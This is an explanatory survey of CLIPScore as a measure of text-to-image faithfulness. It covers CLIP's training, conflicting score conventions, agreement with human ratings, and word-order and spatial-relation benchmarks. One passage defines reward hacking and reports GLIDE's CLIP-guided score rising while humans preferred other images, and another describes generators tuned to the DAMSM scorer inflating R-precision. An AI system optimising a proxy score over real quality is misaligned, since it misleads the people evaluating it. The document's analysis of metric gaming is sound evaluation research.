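# CLIPScore as a measure of text-to-image faithfulness, and how it is gamed

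## How CLIPScore is computed and what it was designed to measure

CLIPScore is an automatic measure of how well an image and a piece of text match. A pair of neural networks called CLIP turns the image into one list of numbers and the text into another, and CLIPScore measures how nearly the two lists point in the same direction. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as a way to grade machine-written captions for photographs. Researchers soon also used it to grade text-to-image generators, which make pictures from written prompts. In that setting, it usually serves as a proxy for faithfulness, meaning how fully an image shows what the prompt describes, as judged by people.

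CLIPScore's appeal is mostly practical. It needs only the image and the text, while older caption metrics need several human-written captions for every image. It also avoids the delay and expense of human raters. Hessel and colleagues scored roughly 4,000 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card.

### CLIP and its training objective

OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in January 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. To cover many subjects, the researchers searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly words and phrases common in English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query.

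CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a single vector with the same number of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how close they are. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Training works on a batch of N pairs at a time, with N = 32,768. The encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors, and the program computes the cosine for every possible combination, an N × N table. The N true pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other N² − N entries are mismatches. If s_ij is the cosine between image i and caption j, the loss is

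$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The left-hand term is small when image i is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The right-hand term is small when caption i is closer to its own image than to the other images. The loss is called "contrastive" because lowering it pulls true pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The logit scale α controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in cosine. It is learned in training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable.

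CLIP's developers first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was too slow. Predicting which words occur, in any order, was easier but still took about four times as much training as the contrastive task (matching images to captions) to reach the same accuracy at recognising objects.

In a batch of random web captions, nearly all the wrong captions describe something else entirely, so a model can do well by recognising the subject of a picture. The loss puts little direct pressure on it to separate "a red cup on a blue plate" from "a blue cup on a red plate", because captions that similar seldom share a batch. The logit scale α also magnifies small differences in cosine. At α = 100, a caption whose cosine is 0.05 higher than a rival's gets about 148 times (e^5) the rival's weight in the loss. CLIP can therefore match pairs well even though its cosines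 stay in a narrow band.

### The formula

Hessel and colleagues used the smallest of OpenAI's Vision Transformer models, ViT-B/32, as the backbone, meaning the particular CLIP model that computes the score. It cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and outputs a vector of 512 numbers. They put the words "A photo depicts" in front of every caption, because this slightly improved agreement with human ratings. With c for the caption's vector and v for the image's, the score is

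$$\text{CLIP-S}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

For a whole set of images, the score is the average over the pairs.

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to make scores easier to read. Hessel and colleagues observed cosines from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4, so the factor stretches them to about 0 to 1, the usual range of other metrics, without changing any ranking. A cosine above 0.4 still gives a score above 1. The cut-off at zero hardly matters, because the team never saw a negative cosine. They kept it because a companion metric, RefCLIPScore, takes a harmonic mean that negative values would break. They also warned that the constant suits only ViT-B/32, since larger CLIP models might spread their cosines differently.

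A low CLIPScore is hard to interpret because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the shared space, so even an unrelated image and text tend to have a positive cosine. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026), which cites this finding from Liang and colleagues (2022), scores all the mismatched pairs in its own data (75 descriptions and 300 synthetic images) and uses that distribution as the baseline. Few papers that report a CLIPScore do this, and without such a baseline a reader cannot tell how far a score is above chance. The paper also notes that its CLIP model accepts only 77 tokens of text, about 50 to 60 words, which many prompts now exceed.

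### One pair, several numbers

If the CLIP embeddings of an image and a prompt have a cosine similarity of 0.31, the original formula gives a CLIPScore of 2.5 × 0.31 = 0.775. Other papers would report a quite different value for the same pair, often also calling it CLIPScore.

*Golden RPG* (2026), a paper on composing images from several regions, defines its "CLIP-Score" as the plain cosine. The TorchMetrics library (Lightning AI, *CLIP Score*) multiplies the cosine by 100 and sets negative values to zero. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (2024) gives the same formula and credits it to Hessel and colleagues, although theirs multiplies by 2.5 rather than 100. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), which describes an early OpenAI text-to-image system, multiplies the cosine by CLIP's logit scale, which is also 100. *Unifying Multimodal Transformer for Bi-directional Image and Text Generation*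 (2021) describes the metric only as a cosine similarity but reports CLIPScores such as 77.2. A cosine of 0.772 would be far above any that Hessel and colleagues observed, so these are presumably original CLIPScores written as percentages.

| Convention | Calculation | Reported value | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIPScore | 2.5 × 0.31 | 0.775 | Hessel and colleagues |
| Original, as a percentage | 100 × 2.5 × 0.31 | 77.5 | probably *Unifying Multimodal Transformer for Bi-directional Image and Text Generation* |
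| Raw cosine | 0.31 | 0.31 | *Golden RPG* |
| Cosine × 100, cut off at zero | 100 × 0.31 | 31 | Lightning AI; *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* |
| Cosine × logit scale | 100 × 0.31 | 31 | Nichol and colleagues |

The conversion is simple arithmetic when the backbone stays the same, but it usually differs between papers. Hessel and colleagues used ViT-B/32, Nichol and colleagues used ViT-B/16, and both *Golden RPG* and the TorchMetrics default use a ViT-L/14, so two papers that both report a score of 31 may not have equally good matches. The TorchMetrics documentation also presents the scale as running from 0 to 100, which can mislead readers because the practical ceiling for ViT-B/32 would be about 40 on the cosines that Hessel and colleagues observed.

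### CLIP R-precision

R-precision, a second CLIP-based measure, avoids the question of scale by ranking prompts. For each generated image, a scoring model ranks the true prompt among distractor prompts, usually with 100 candidates in total. The result is the percentage of images for which the true prompt ranks first.

R-precision is older than CLIP. Researchers used to compute it with an image-text model called DAMSM, and many of them also trained their generators against DAMSM. *DSE-GAN* (2022) notes that, as a result, many generators had reported R-precision well above that of real images. In *Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Park, Azadi and colleagues (2021) proposed CLIP R-precision as the remedy, with CLIP fine-tuned on the bird and flower datasets they used. On ordinary bird captions from their colour test, DM-GAN and ControlGAN, both trained with DAMSM, fell from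 64.6% to 53.5% and from 56.4% to 39.5% when CLIP replaced DAMSM in the metric. DF-GAN, which had never used DAMSM, fell only from 32.8% to 29.1%. Some of any drop could come from CLIP being a different ranker, but the pattern fits Park and colleagues' explanation that training had tuned DM-GAN and ControlGAN to the model used to score them. CLIP was a fair replacement in 2021 because none of these generators had used it.

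R-precision depends heavily on the distractors. *Unifying Multimodal Transformer for Bi-directional Image and Text Generation* computed it with CLIP and found that the same model scored 69.9% when the distractors were drawn at random from other test captions, but 40.7% when they were made by swapping one word of the true caption for another of the same category. A CLIP R-precision figure therefore means little unless the paper describes its distractors. The term "CLIP score" can also be ambiguous, since *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) uses it for R-precision.

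### The 2021 tests were about captions

Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on collections of captions that people had already judged. They compared it mostly with reference-based metrics, such as BLEU-4, METEOR and SPICE, which score a candidate caption against captions that people wrote for the same image.

Two of the main tests use Kendall's τ to measure how well the metric agrees with human raters. τ is the share of pairs of rated items that the metric and the raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, with an adjustment for ties. Papers multiply it by 100, so a τ of 50 means that, ties aside, the metric and the raters order three out of four pairs the same way.

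On Flickr8K-Expert, a set of about 17,000 expert ratings of captions on a scale from 1 to 4, CLIPScore, which uses no reference captions, reached 51.2. The best competitor, ViLBERTScore-F, reached 50.1, SPICE 44.9 and BLEU-4 30.8, all using four or five references. On Composite, which holds 12,000 judgments, CLIPScore reached 53.8, against 52.4 for ViLBERTScore-F and 40.3 for SPICE. CLIPScore's lead over ViLBERTScore-F is small, but its lead over the metrics that most captioning papers reported in 2021 is large.

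These correlations depend on how the human ratings are combined. Each Flickr8K-Expert caption has three ratings, and Hessel and colleagues followed the common practice of treating them as separate items. Averaging the three first raises SPICE's τ from 44.9 to 52.9. Values of τ from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers handled the ratings in the same way.

Another test paired each true caption with a copy in which one noun phrase had been swapped for a plausible wrong one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". CLIPScore was higher for the true caption 87.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Metrics given four reference captions could do better (CIDEr reached 90.6%), but among those given one reference, only a variant of BERTScore beat CLIPScore, at 88.6%. To check whether CLIP had simply memorised the test images from the web, the authors also gathered 250 personal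 photographs that had never been posted online. They obtained two machine captions for each, and three of the authors chose the more accurate one. CLIPScore matched the majority choice in 86% of cases. Always choosing the shorter caption would have matched it in 72%, so the result is real but less striking than it looks.

CLIPScore clearly failed on news captions. For pictures from the *New York Times*, it agreed with people on the better of two captions 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR and 91% for BLEU-4. The comparison somewhat favored METEOR and BLEU-4, because annotators had to say which caption was closer to the published one, and both metrics compute closeness to a reference. But CLIPScore still has a real problem with news captions, which can contain information the picture doesn't show. One published caption, for example, explained that a Manhattan home was on a tour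 by the Junior League of New York.

The result was similar for captions written in a "personality", such as dramatic or sympathetic. People found these more engaging than plain descriptions 65% of the time, but CLIPScore was higher for the plain description 80% of the time. Hessel and colleagues therefore recommended the metric for judging whether a caption literally describes what is visible in a photograph.

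### From grading captions to grading images

The cosine in CLIPScore is the same whether the text or the image is being evaluated, so the same formula can score both captions and generated images. However, evidence that it works for captions doesn't readily carry over to generated images.

The pairwise tests fixed the image and varied the captions. The rating collections pooled many images into one ranking, but people were still grading captions for given images. Text-to-image evaluation fixes the prompt and varies the image. Suppose, for illustration, that a cosine is the sum of three parts: how well the image and text match, an amount that depends only on the image, and an amount that depends only on the text. The image-only part cancels out when comparing two captions for one photograph, but not when comparing two images for one prompt. A style, a generator artefact or any other visual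 property that raises CLIP's cosines for reasons unrelated to the prompt could then decide the comparison, and testing captions against a fixed photograph would not have revealed this.

Captioning systems and image generators also make different mistakes. A captioning system typically names an object that isn't in the image. An image generator may draw every object in the prompt but give one the colour meant for another, or fuse two of them together. Captions with a swapped noun don't represent these image-generation errors well.

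Text-to-image papers mostly use CLIPScore to compare whole systems by their average scores, and the 2021 evidence for this use was weak even for captions. It covered only 12 captioning systems, two of which had submitted identical outputs, and the rank correlations with two human measures were 0.59 and 0.63. Hessel and colleagues thought this benchmark was probably no longer useful for fine comparisons between metrics. CLIPScore may still work well for generated images, but that needed to be tested separately against human ratings.

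*GODIVA*, a text-to-video system from April 2021, scored its output by averaging CLIP's similarity between the prompt and each frame. It then divided the result by the real video's score for the same text, to reduce CLIP's influence. In October 2021, *Unifying Multimodal Transformer for Bi-directional Image and Text Generation* extended CLIPScore from captions to generated images, on the grounds that CLIP is a powerful model for image-text consistency and that the metric already existed for captions.

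That October paper also trained the generator to maximise max(cos, 0), which is CLIPScore without the constant, and then reported CLIPScore among its results. The score was 77.2 with this training and 72.5 with a loss based on the similarity of image features instead. The gain alone would prove little, but other evidence supported it. R-precision computed with ViLBERT, a different model, also rose, and ten volunteers who compared images for 300 captions favoured the CLIP-trained version. Hessel and colleagues had suggested a similar use in captioning, with CLIPScore as a possible reinforcement learning reward for systems that write literal captions.

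A proxy is a measurable score used in place of the quality one cares about, as CLIPScore is used in place of human-judged faithfulness. A reward is a score that someone trains, guides or selects a generator to increase. Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises but the quality it stands for stays the same or gets worse. Nichol and colleagues suspected a case of it in December 2021. Steering GLIDE with CLIP raised its CLIP score far more than a rival method did, but human judges found that the rival method's images matched the captions better.

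## Human ratings of generated images compared with CLIPScore

From 2022 on, several research groups ran the test that the 2021 work on captions had left open. They generated images from prompts, asked people how well each image matched its prompt, and checked the answers against CLIPScore. The results run from no better than chance to about three correct choices in four. Some of that spread is real, because CLIPScore copes better with some prompts than with others. But papers also use "agreement with human judgment" for three different things:

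- whether scores and ratings rise and fall together over a mixed collection of images
- whether the better of two images for the same prompt gets the higher score
- whether the better of two generators gets the higher average score

### How a metric can pass one test and fail another

Suppose generators A and B each make one image for an easy prompt and one for a hard prompt. People rate the four images from 1 to 5, and two metrics score them. The numbers are invented.

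| Image | Human rating | Metric X | Metric Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, generator A | 5 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Easy prompt, generator B | 4 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Hard prompt, generator A | 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Hard prompt, generator B | 1 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Most studies report Spearman's ρ, which compares the order of the scores with the order of the ratings. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Metric X has a ρ of 0.6, which would be a good result in this literature, but it gives the worse image the higher score on both prompts, and its averages (0.25 for A and 0.27 for B) put the worse generator first. Its ρ is positive only because it gives lower scores on the harder prompt. Metric Y has a ρ of −0.6, which looks very poor, but it gives the better image the higher score on both prompts and ranks the generators correctly.

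CLIPScore is probably somewhat less reliable for comparing images from different prompts than images that share a prompt, because any part of the cosine that depends only on the text cancels out when the prompt is the same but adds noise when it differs. The requested style can also distort comparisons between prompts. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is on the low side for a realistic image but high for pixel art.

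Ranking generators by averaging scores over many prompts reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If a metric picks the better image only 55% of the time and its mistakes are random, it will still almost always favour the better generator on most of 1,000 prompts. Adding prompts won't help if the mistakes come from a visual style that raises one generator's cosine similarities.

### Correlation across images

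Most of the evidence is of this kind, and much of it comes from papers that introduce a competitor to CLIPScore. The competitors are usually VQA-based metrics, which use a visual question answering (VQA) model to answer questions, based on the prompt's content, about the image.

TIFA, an early alternative to CLIPScore, uses GPT-3 to turn the prompt into questions with known answers ("are there three dogs?"). A VQA model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested it on 800 images, made from 160 prompts by five generators: minDALL-E, VQ-Diffusion and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Two people rated each image from 1 to 5. The correlation with their ratings (ρ) was 0.33 for CLIPScore and 0.60 for TIFA. Captioning the image automatically and comparing the caption with the prompt using the METEOR metric did about as well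 as CLIPScore, at 0.34.

The rating instructions somewhat favored TIFA because they asked raters to count how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, which is close to what TIFA computes. Raters also had to treat a missing object's attributes as missing.

Cho and colleagues collected new ratings for the same 160 prompts and five generators. CLIPScore's ρ fell from 0.33 to 0.28. TIFA's fell from 0.60 to 0.35 with an mPLUG model answering the questions, the same family that Hu and colleagues had used. The METEOR method was now ahead of both, at 0.38. The new raters may not be the only reason for TIFA's drop, since the two teams may have used different mPLUG models. Still, TIFA's lead over CLIPScore was clearly less secure than it had first appeared.

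Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), Cho and colleagues' proposed metric, also uses questions, but each covers a single fact, and a "no" to "is there a motorcycle?" also counts as a "no" to "is the motorcycle blue?". DSG reached 0.57 with Google's PaLI answering the questions, but only 0.44 with InstructBLIP, another VQA model. TIFA's questions did slightly better with InstructBLIP, at 0.46. The performance of a VQA-based metric therefore depends on both its questions and the model that answers them, much as CLIPScore's depends on its backbone.

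VQAScore replaces the list of questions with a single one, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no", where {text} is the whole prompt. The score is the probability that a VQA model assigns to "Yes". *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak et al., 2024) compares VQAScore with CLIPScore on several existing sets of ratings. Three of these sets label each image as matching its prompt or not, and for them the paper reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen matching image outscores a randomly chosen mismatched one. CLIPScore's AUROC was 49% on DrawBench, about what guessing would give, 61% on EditBench and 64% on COCO-T2I. VQAScore, using the paper's own VQA model, reached 85%, 77% and 85%.

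The same team built GenAI-Bench, 1,600 prompts written with two professional designers to test skills such as counting, comparison and negation. Three people rated images for 527 of the prompts, from six generators that included DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6. Kendall's τ (the pair-ordering measure used in the caption tests) was 0.15 for CLIPScore and 0.38 for VQAScore. This is among CLIPScore's worst results in the comparisons here, but it is unclear how much of the weakness is due to the generators, which were the strongest in any of the comparisons, and how much to the prompts, which were unusually hard.

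### The T2I-CompBench++ comparison

The TIFA, DSG and VQAScore papers each tested their own metric. Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), who had no metric of their own to promote, computed 12 metrics in *Evaluating the Evaluators* on 2,400 human-rated images from an existing benchmark, T2I-CompBench++. The table gives Spearman's ρ for CLIPScore, three VQA-based metrics and whichever of the 12 did best.

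| Type of prompt | CLIPScore | TIFA | DSG | VQAScore | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 | DA Score, 0.77 |
| Shape | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.41 | ImageReward, 0.52 |
| Texture | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.70 | ImageReward, 0.73 |
| 2D spatial relations | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.53 | VQAScore, 0.53 |
| 3D spatial relations | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.34 | DSG, 0.43 |
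| Non-spatial relations | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | HPS, 0.54 |
| Counting | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 | TIFA, 0.53 |
| Complex prompts | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.64 | VQAScore, 0.64 |

DA Score, another VQA-based metric, checks whether each object has the attribute the prompt gives it. ImageReward and HPS (Human Preference Score) are image-text models fine-tuned on human choices between images, with HPS starting from CLIP.

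CLIPScore is not among the top three metrics in any of the eight categories. The gap is widest for colour, where DA Score's correlation is nearly three times as high. The simple average of the correlations across categories is 0.34 for CLIPScore, 0.42 for TIFA, 0.47 for DSG, 0.51 for ImageReward and 0.53 for VQAScore.

VQA-based metrics do not always outperform CLIPScore, though. CLIPScore beats TIFA in four of the eight categories: texture, non-spatial relations, and 2D and 3D spatial relations. On 2D spatial relations, it beats four of the five VQA-based metrics in the study. Only VQAScore beats it in every category, and its lead on 3D relations is just 0.02. If the images are evenly divided, each category has 300, which makes the sampling error on a correlation of 0.3 roughly ±0.1. Many of the smaller gaps in the table may therefore be noise, but the large ones for colour, counting and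 complex prompts are not.

CLIPScore's values cluster in the middle of its range, which Kasaei and colleagues count as a defect because it makes quality differences hard to see. The differences are hard to see in the raw numbers, but a narrow range does not by itself harm a ranking. A more serious problem is that scores from VQA-based metrics often cluster near 1.0, so these metrics separate the stronger images poorly. This saturation, where a metric stops distinguishing images that people can still tell apart, will matter more as generators improve.

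All the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and four methods built on Stable Diffusion (Structured Diffusion, Composable Diffusion, Attend-and-Excite and GORS). These systems often left out whole objects or gave them the wrong colours. The comparison is good evidence about which metrics detect such errors, but much weaker evidence about how metrics perform on current generators, whose remaining mistakes are likely to be smaller. Even in GenAI-Bench, the newest generators are DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6, both from late 2023.

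### The effect of the prompt mix

CLIPScore's correlation with human ratings on T2I-CompBench++ ranges from 0.22 to 0.54 depending on the type of prompt, so a single figure for a whole benchmark partly reflects which prompts its designers chose. The same is true of the VQA-based metrics. Cho and colleagues split their results by the source of the prompt and found that TIFA, with PaLI answering its questions, had a ρ of 0.30 on ordinary photo captions and 0.59 on DrawBench prompts. DSG varied less, from 0.53 to 0.64 across the four sources.

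CLIPScore's 0.54 for texture, its best category, may overstate how well it judges texture. Lin and colleagues point out that 40% of the 1,000 machine-written texture prompts in the original T2I-CompBench use the word "metallic". If the rated images have a similar mix, the figure may mostly reflect CLIP's ability to recognise metal.

A mix of easy and hard prompts can also raise a correlation in the way Metric X did, because the correlation partly reflects how well a metric separates prompts that usually work from prompts that tend to go wrong. That ability is needed to clean mismatched pairs out of a dataset, but it doesn't help someone choose the best of four images generated from one prompt.

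### Picking the better image for one prompt

Wang, Saharia and colleagues (2022), in *Imagen Editor and EditBench*, argued for testing this directly, because comparing images made for different prompts is hard even for people. Their benchmark, EditBench, covers inpainting, where a model fills in a masked region of an image to match a prompt. It has 240 images with three prompts each: a description of the full picture, a short description of the masked object ("a metal cat") and a longer one with several attributes. The team tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 2 and two versions of Google's Imagen Editor, one trained with randomly placed masks.

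The comparison used 10,000 pairs of generated images that shared a prompt. The image that people rated better also had the higher CLIPScore in 70% of pairs for full descriptions, 76% for short object descriptions and 68% for detailed object descriptions. Guessing would give 50%. For the two kinds of object description, only the area around the mask was scored. CLIP R-precision matched the human ratings less often in every condition.

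These figures look far better than the correlations above, partly because the test was easier. Wang and colleagues left out pairs with equal human scores, so raters had noticed a difference in every remaining pair. Holding the prompt fixed may also have helped. On EditBench images, Lin and colleagues reported an AUROC of 61% for CLIPScore, which is also a share of correctly ordered pairs, but the two images in a pair can come from different prompts. The comparison is loose because the studies used different labels and possibly different CLIP models, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if score differences due to the text alone add noise across prompts.

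Lin and colleagues filtered the noisy test set of Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between two images for one prompt, down to 100 clean pairs. CLIPScore matched the human choice on 76% of them and VQAScore on 84%. PickScore, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic choices, matched it on 70%, as did DSG. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the order of these metrics is uncertain, but CLIPScore clearly did better than the 50% expected from guessing.

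### Ranking generators

Text-to-image papers mainly use CLIPScore to compare whole systems. This use still has the least evidence behind it, because a study with thousands of rated images may cover only five or six generators.

On EditBench, human raters put the full Imagen Editor first, 10 to 13 percentage points above the runner-up. The other three models were closer together. For two of the three prompt types, the version trained with random masks came second, DALL-E 2 third and Stable Diffusion last. CLIPScore also put the full Imagen Editor first, at 31.5, but ranked Stable Diffusion second at 29.7, followed by the random-mask version at 29.6 and DALL-E 2 at 29.1. R-precision reversed the order of the lower three, but all four models scored between 95% and 99% on it, which left little room to separate them.

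Four models are too few for any statistics, so Wang and colleagues also created artificial "hybrid" models by picking one of the available images at random for each prompt. Given four hybrids, CLIPScore ranked the one with the highest human score first 39% to 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This test is harder than real use in one way, because random mixtures of the same four models end up close in quality. But it is also too easy, because every hybrid contains a similar share of each model's images, so any style that raises CLIP's cosines is spread evenly over all of them. When two real generators are compared, such a style can favor one over the other.

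Wang and colleagues concluded from these results that CLIPScore was the most useful automatic metric for tuning and selecting models, but that human evaluation was still essential. That seems fair for 2022, when the alternatives they tested were other ways of using CLIP.

VQA-based metrics can also rank models wrongly. Cho and colleagues had both PaLI and people answer the DSG questions about images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from versions of Google's Imagen and Muse. Across all 1,060 prompts, both ranked Imagen first, Muse second and Stable Diffusion third. But PaLI's average scores were much too high, at 81% to 84% compared with 59% to 66% from people, and they put Imagen only 0.5 points ahead of Muse, compared with 3.1 points in the human scores. On the counting prompts, PaLI's ranking was the exact reverse of the human one.

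| Answers to questions about counting prompts | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Imagen version | Muse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.0% | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| PaLI | 70.4% | 72.1% | 72.5% |

The differences between the human ratings here are small, so the true order is uncertain. PaLI's errors are clearer on rendered text (legible words inside an image). People judged the requested words to be correct at most 5% of the time for each of the three generators, whereas PaLI's figure was above 70%, because it answered yes for almost any image that contained writing. The GenAI-Bench results are more encouraging for VQAScore, which matched the human ratings in placing DALL-E 3 first on nearly every skill. But DALL-E 3 was well ahead, with an average human rating of 4.3 out of 5 on the simpler prompts, compared with 3.9 for second-placed Midjourney v6 and 3.1 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which came last.

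### How much rater disagreement can explain

Some of CLIPScore's shortfall might be noise in the ratings, because no metric can agree perfectly with raters who disagree with one another. Krippendorff's α measures agreement among raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Hu and colleagues measured an α of 0.67 for the TIFA ratings, and Lin and colleagues measured 0.72 for ratings of the GenAI-Bench images.

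As a rough approximation, one can treat α as the reliability of a single rater. The average of k raters then has reliability

$$R = \frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

and even a perfect metric would correlate with that average at only about √R. For TIFA, with two raters per image, R is 0.80 and the ceiling is 0.90. For GenAI-Bench, with three, the ceiling is 0.94. Dividing CLIPScore's 0.33 on the TIFA images by 0.90 raises it only to 0.37, so noisy raters explain very little of the gap.

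However, α measures only the disagreement among people who follow the same instructions. It doesn't measure how ratings would change with other raters or another rating guide, and TIFA's drop from 0.60 to 0.35 on newly collected ratings suggests that this can matter more. Agreement also depends on what people judge. When Hu and colleagues had people answer TIFA's individual questions about an image instead of giving one overall rating, α rose to 0.88. Some prompts don't allow much agreement. Cho and colleagues found that raters disagreed about whether a picture was "highly detailed" and couldn't reliably judge whether one was "8k", both of which real users put in their prompts.

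### Faithfulness and preference

Hu and colleagues told their raters to ignore image quality and judge only whether the picture matched the text. Other studies ask people which image they prefer, and their answers also depend on beauty, realism and anatomical errors such as extra fingers. A metric can do well on one kind of judgment and badly on the other, so a low score on a preference test is not in itself evidence that CLIPScore measures faithfulness badly.

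The best-known preference result comes from *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (2023), for which Wu, Sun and colleagues collected 25,205 choices from a Discord server where people used Stable Diffusion. A user typed a prompt, usually got four images back, and sent one to the bot for refinement. The team took that image as the preferred one. On 5,000 of these choices, the image with the highest CLIP score was the user's pick 32.9% of the time. Guessing would match the user's pick 26.1% of the time (slightly more than a quarter, since some prompts had only two or three images), and human participants matched it 42.0% of the time. CLIP's improvement over guessing was therefore about 43% as large as the human participants' improvement.

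An aesthetic classifier that never saw the prompt matched people's choices 31.4% of the time, almost as often as CLIP. Much of what decided these choices evidently had little to do with the prompt. The images in each set came from one model and one prompt, so they may often have been about equally faithful.

People disagree far more about which image is better than about faithfulness, so even a good metric will agree with them less often. In a second test, Wu and colleagues showed people 398 pairs of images, with one from DALL·E and one from Stable Diffusion in each pair. Two people agreed on the better image 63.5% of the time on average, and CLIP agreed with a person 56.8% of the time. The team also fine-tuned CLIP on the Discord choices to make HPS, which others later used as a reward. HPS agreed with a person 61.5% of the time, close to the human level.

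Training on preferences doesn't reliably produce a better measure of faithfulness. Wu and colleagues observed that HPS gives more weight than CLIP to aesthetic quality and less to the direct match with the prompt. On T2I-CompBench++, HPS still correlated better with the human scores than CLIPScore did in six of eight categories, but PickScore did worse than CLIPScore in seven. On GenAI-Bench, PickScore did better than CLIPScore, with a τ of 0.26 compared with 0.15, while HPSv2, the successor to HPS, did worse, at 0.10.

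## Tests that change a few words of the prompt

Correlation with human ratings measures how well a metric detects the errors in the rated images. To find out which errors CLIPScore misses, researchers take an image with a correct caption, edit the caption so that its meaning changes but its words stay mostly the same, and check whether the score falls. If "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" get the same score for one picture, the score cannot be used to tell whether a generator gave each object the right colour.

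Most of these tests examine CLIP's cosine similarity, which ranks captions almost the same way as CLIPScore with the same backbone. Any part of the cosine that depends only on the text can affect the result, which caused problems for several of the tests.

### Word order and attribute binding

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) pairs two images with two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four experts made 400 of these sets by hand. A model's text score is the share of sets in which it rates the correct caption above the other one for both images. Its image score is the share in which it rates the correct image above the other one for both captions. Its group score is the share in which it does both.

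| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

The image score is the closest to text-to-image evaluation, because it fixes the prompt and compares images. CLIP scores far below chance on it, which can happen when one of the two images has the higher cosine with both captions, since the set then counts as a failure. This suggests that differences between the images unrelated to the caption often affect the cosine more than word order does. When both images came from the same photo series, CLIP's image score was zero.

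Winoground tests more than word order. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022), as cited in *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), found that 19.5% of the sets need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. Some sets are also easier than they look. In 26 of them, the swap often changes what the words mean, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". CLIP's text score on these was 81%, slightly above the human score of 77%. On the 233 sets that reorder verbs, adjectives or prepositions, CLIP scored 23%.

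A much larger benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order), tests these skills separately. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues built it mostly from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, attributes and relations (*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, 2022). Its 28,748 attribution cases test binding, or linking each attribute to the right object. In one, the right caption is "the crouched cat and the open door", and the wrong one swaps the adjectives. CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right caption 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BLIP, another image-text model, reached 88%, so the task is not unreasonably hard.

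ARO also tests whether a model can pick the original caption out of five versions, four of which have their words scrambled. Chance is 20%, and CLIP scored 46% on COCO and 59% on Flickr30k. CLIP's cosine similarity clearly responds to word order, but often too weakly to rank the original caption first.

### Spatial relations

To test relations, ARO swaps the two objects, so that "the dog is behind the tree" becomes "the tree is behind the dog". Yuksekgonul and colleagues give CLIP's average accuracy as 63% in their main text but 59% in their detailed results, where CLIP averaged 61% on verbs and 56% on spatial relations.

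The spatial average overstates CLIP's accuracy because it weights each relation equally, so "beneath", with 10 cases, counts as much as "to the left of", with 7,741. CLIP was right 80% of the time on "beneath" and 49% of the time on both "to the left of" and "to the right of". Weighted by the number of cases, its spatial accuracy is about 50%, the same as guessing. None of the other models in the comparison scored above 52% on left and right.

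### Wrong captions that give themselves away

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can often solve ARO and similar tests without looking at the image. For example, a model can reject "The grass is eating the horse" because it is an unlikely caption for any photograph. The researchers scored captions with two text-only models, one that estimates plausibility and one that checks grammar. On nine of ten tasks from earlier benchmarks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

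This made the tests easier than intended, so it doesn't excuse CLIP's poor results. But it casts doubt on any better results from later models, which may only have learned to recognise odd sentences. Winoground's text score avoids this problem because each caption is correct for one of the two images. A text-only model must choose the same caption for both images, so it always fails.

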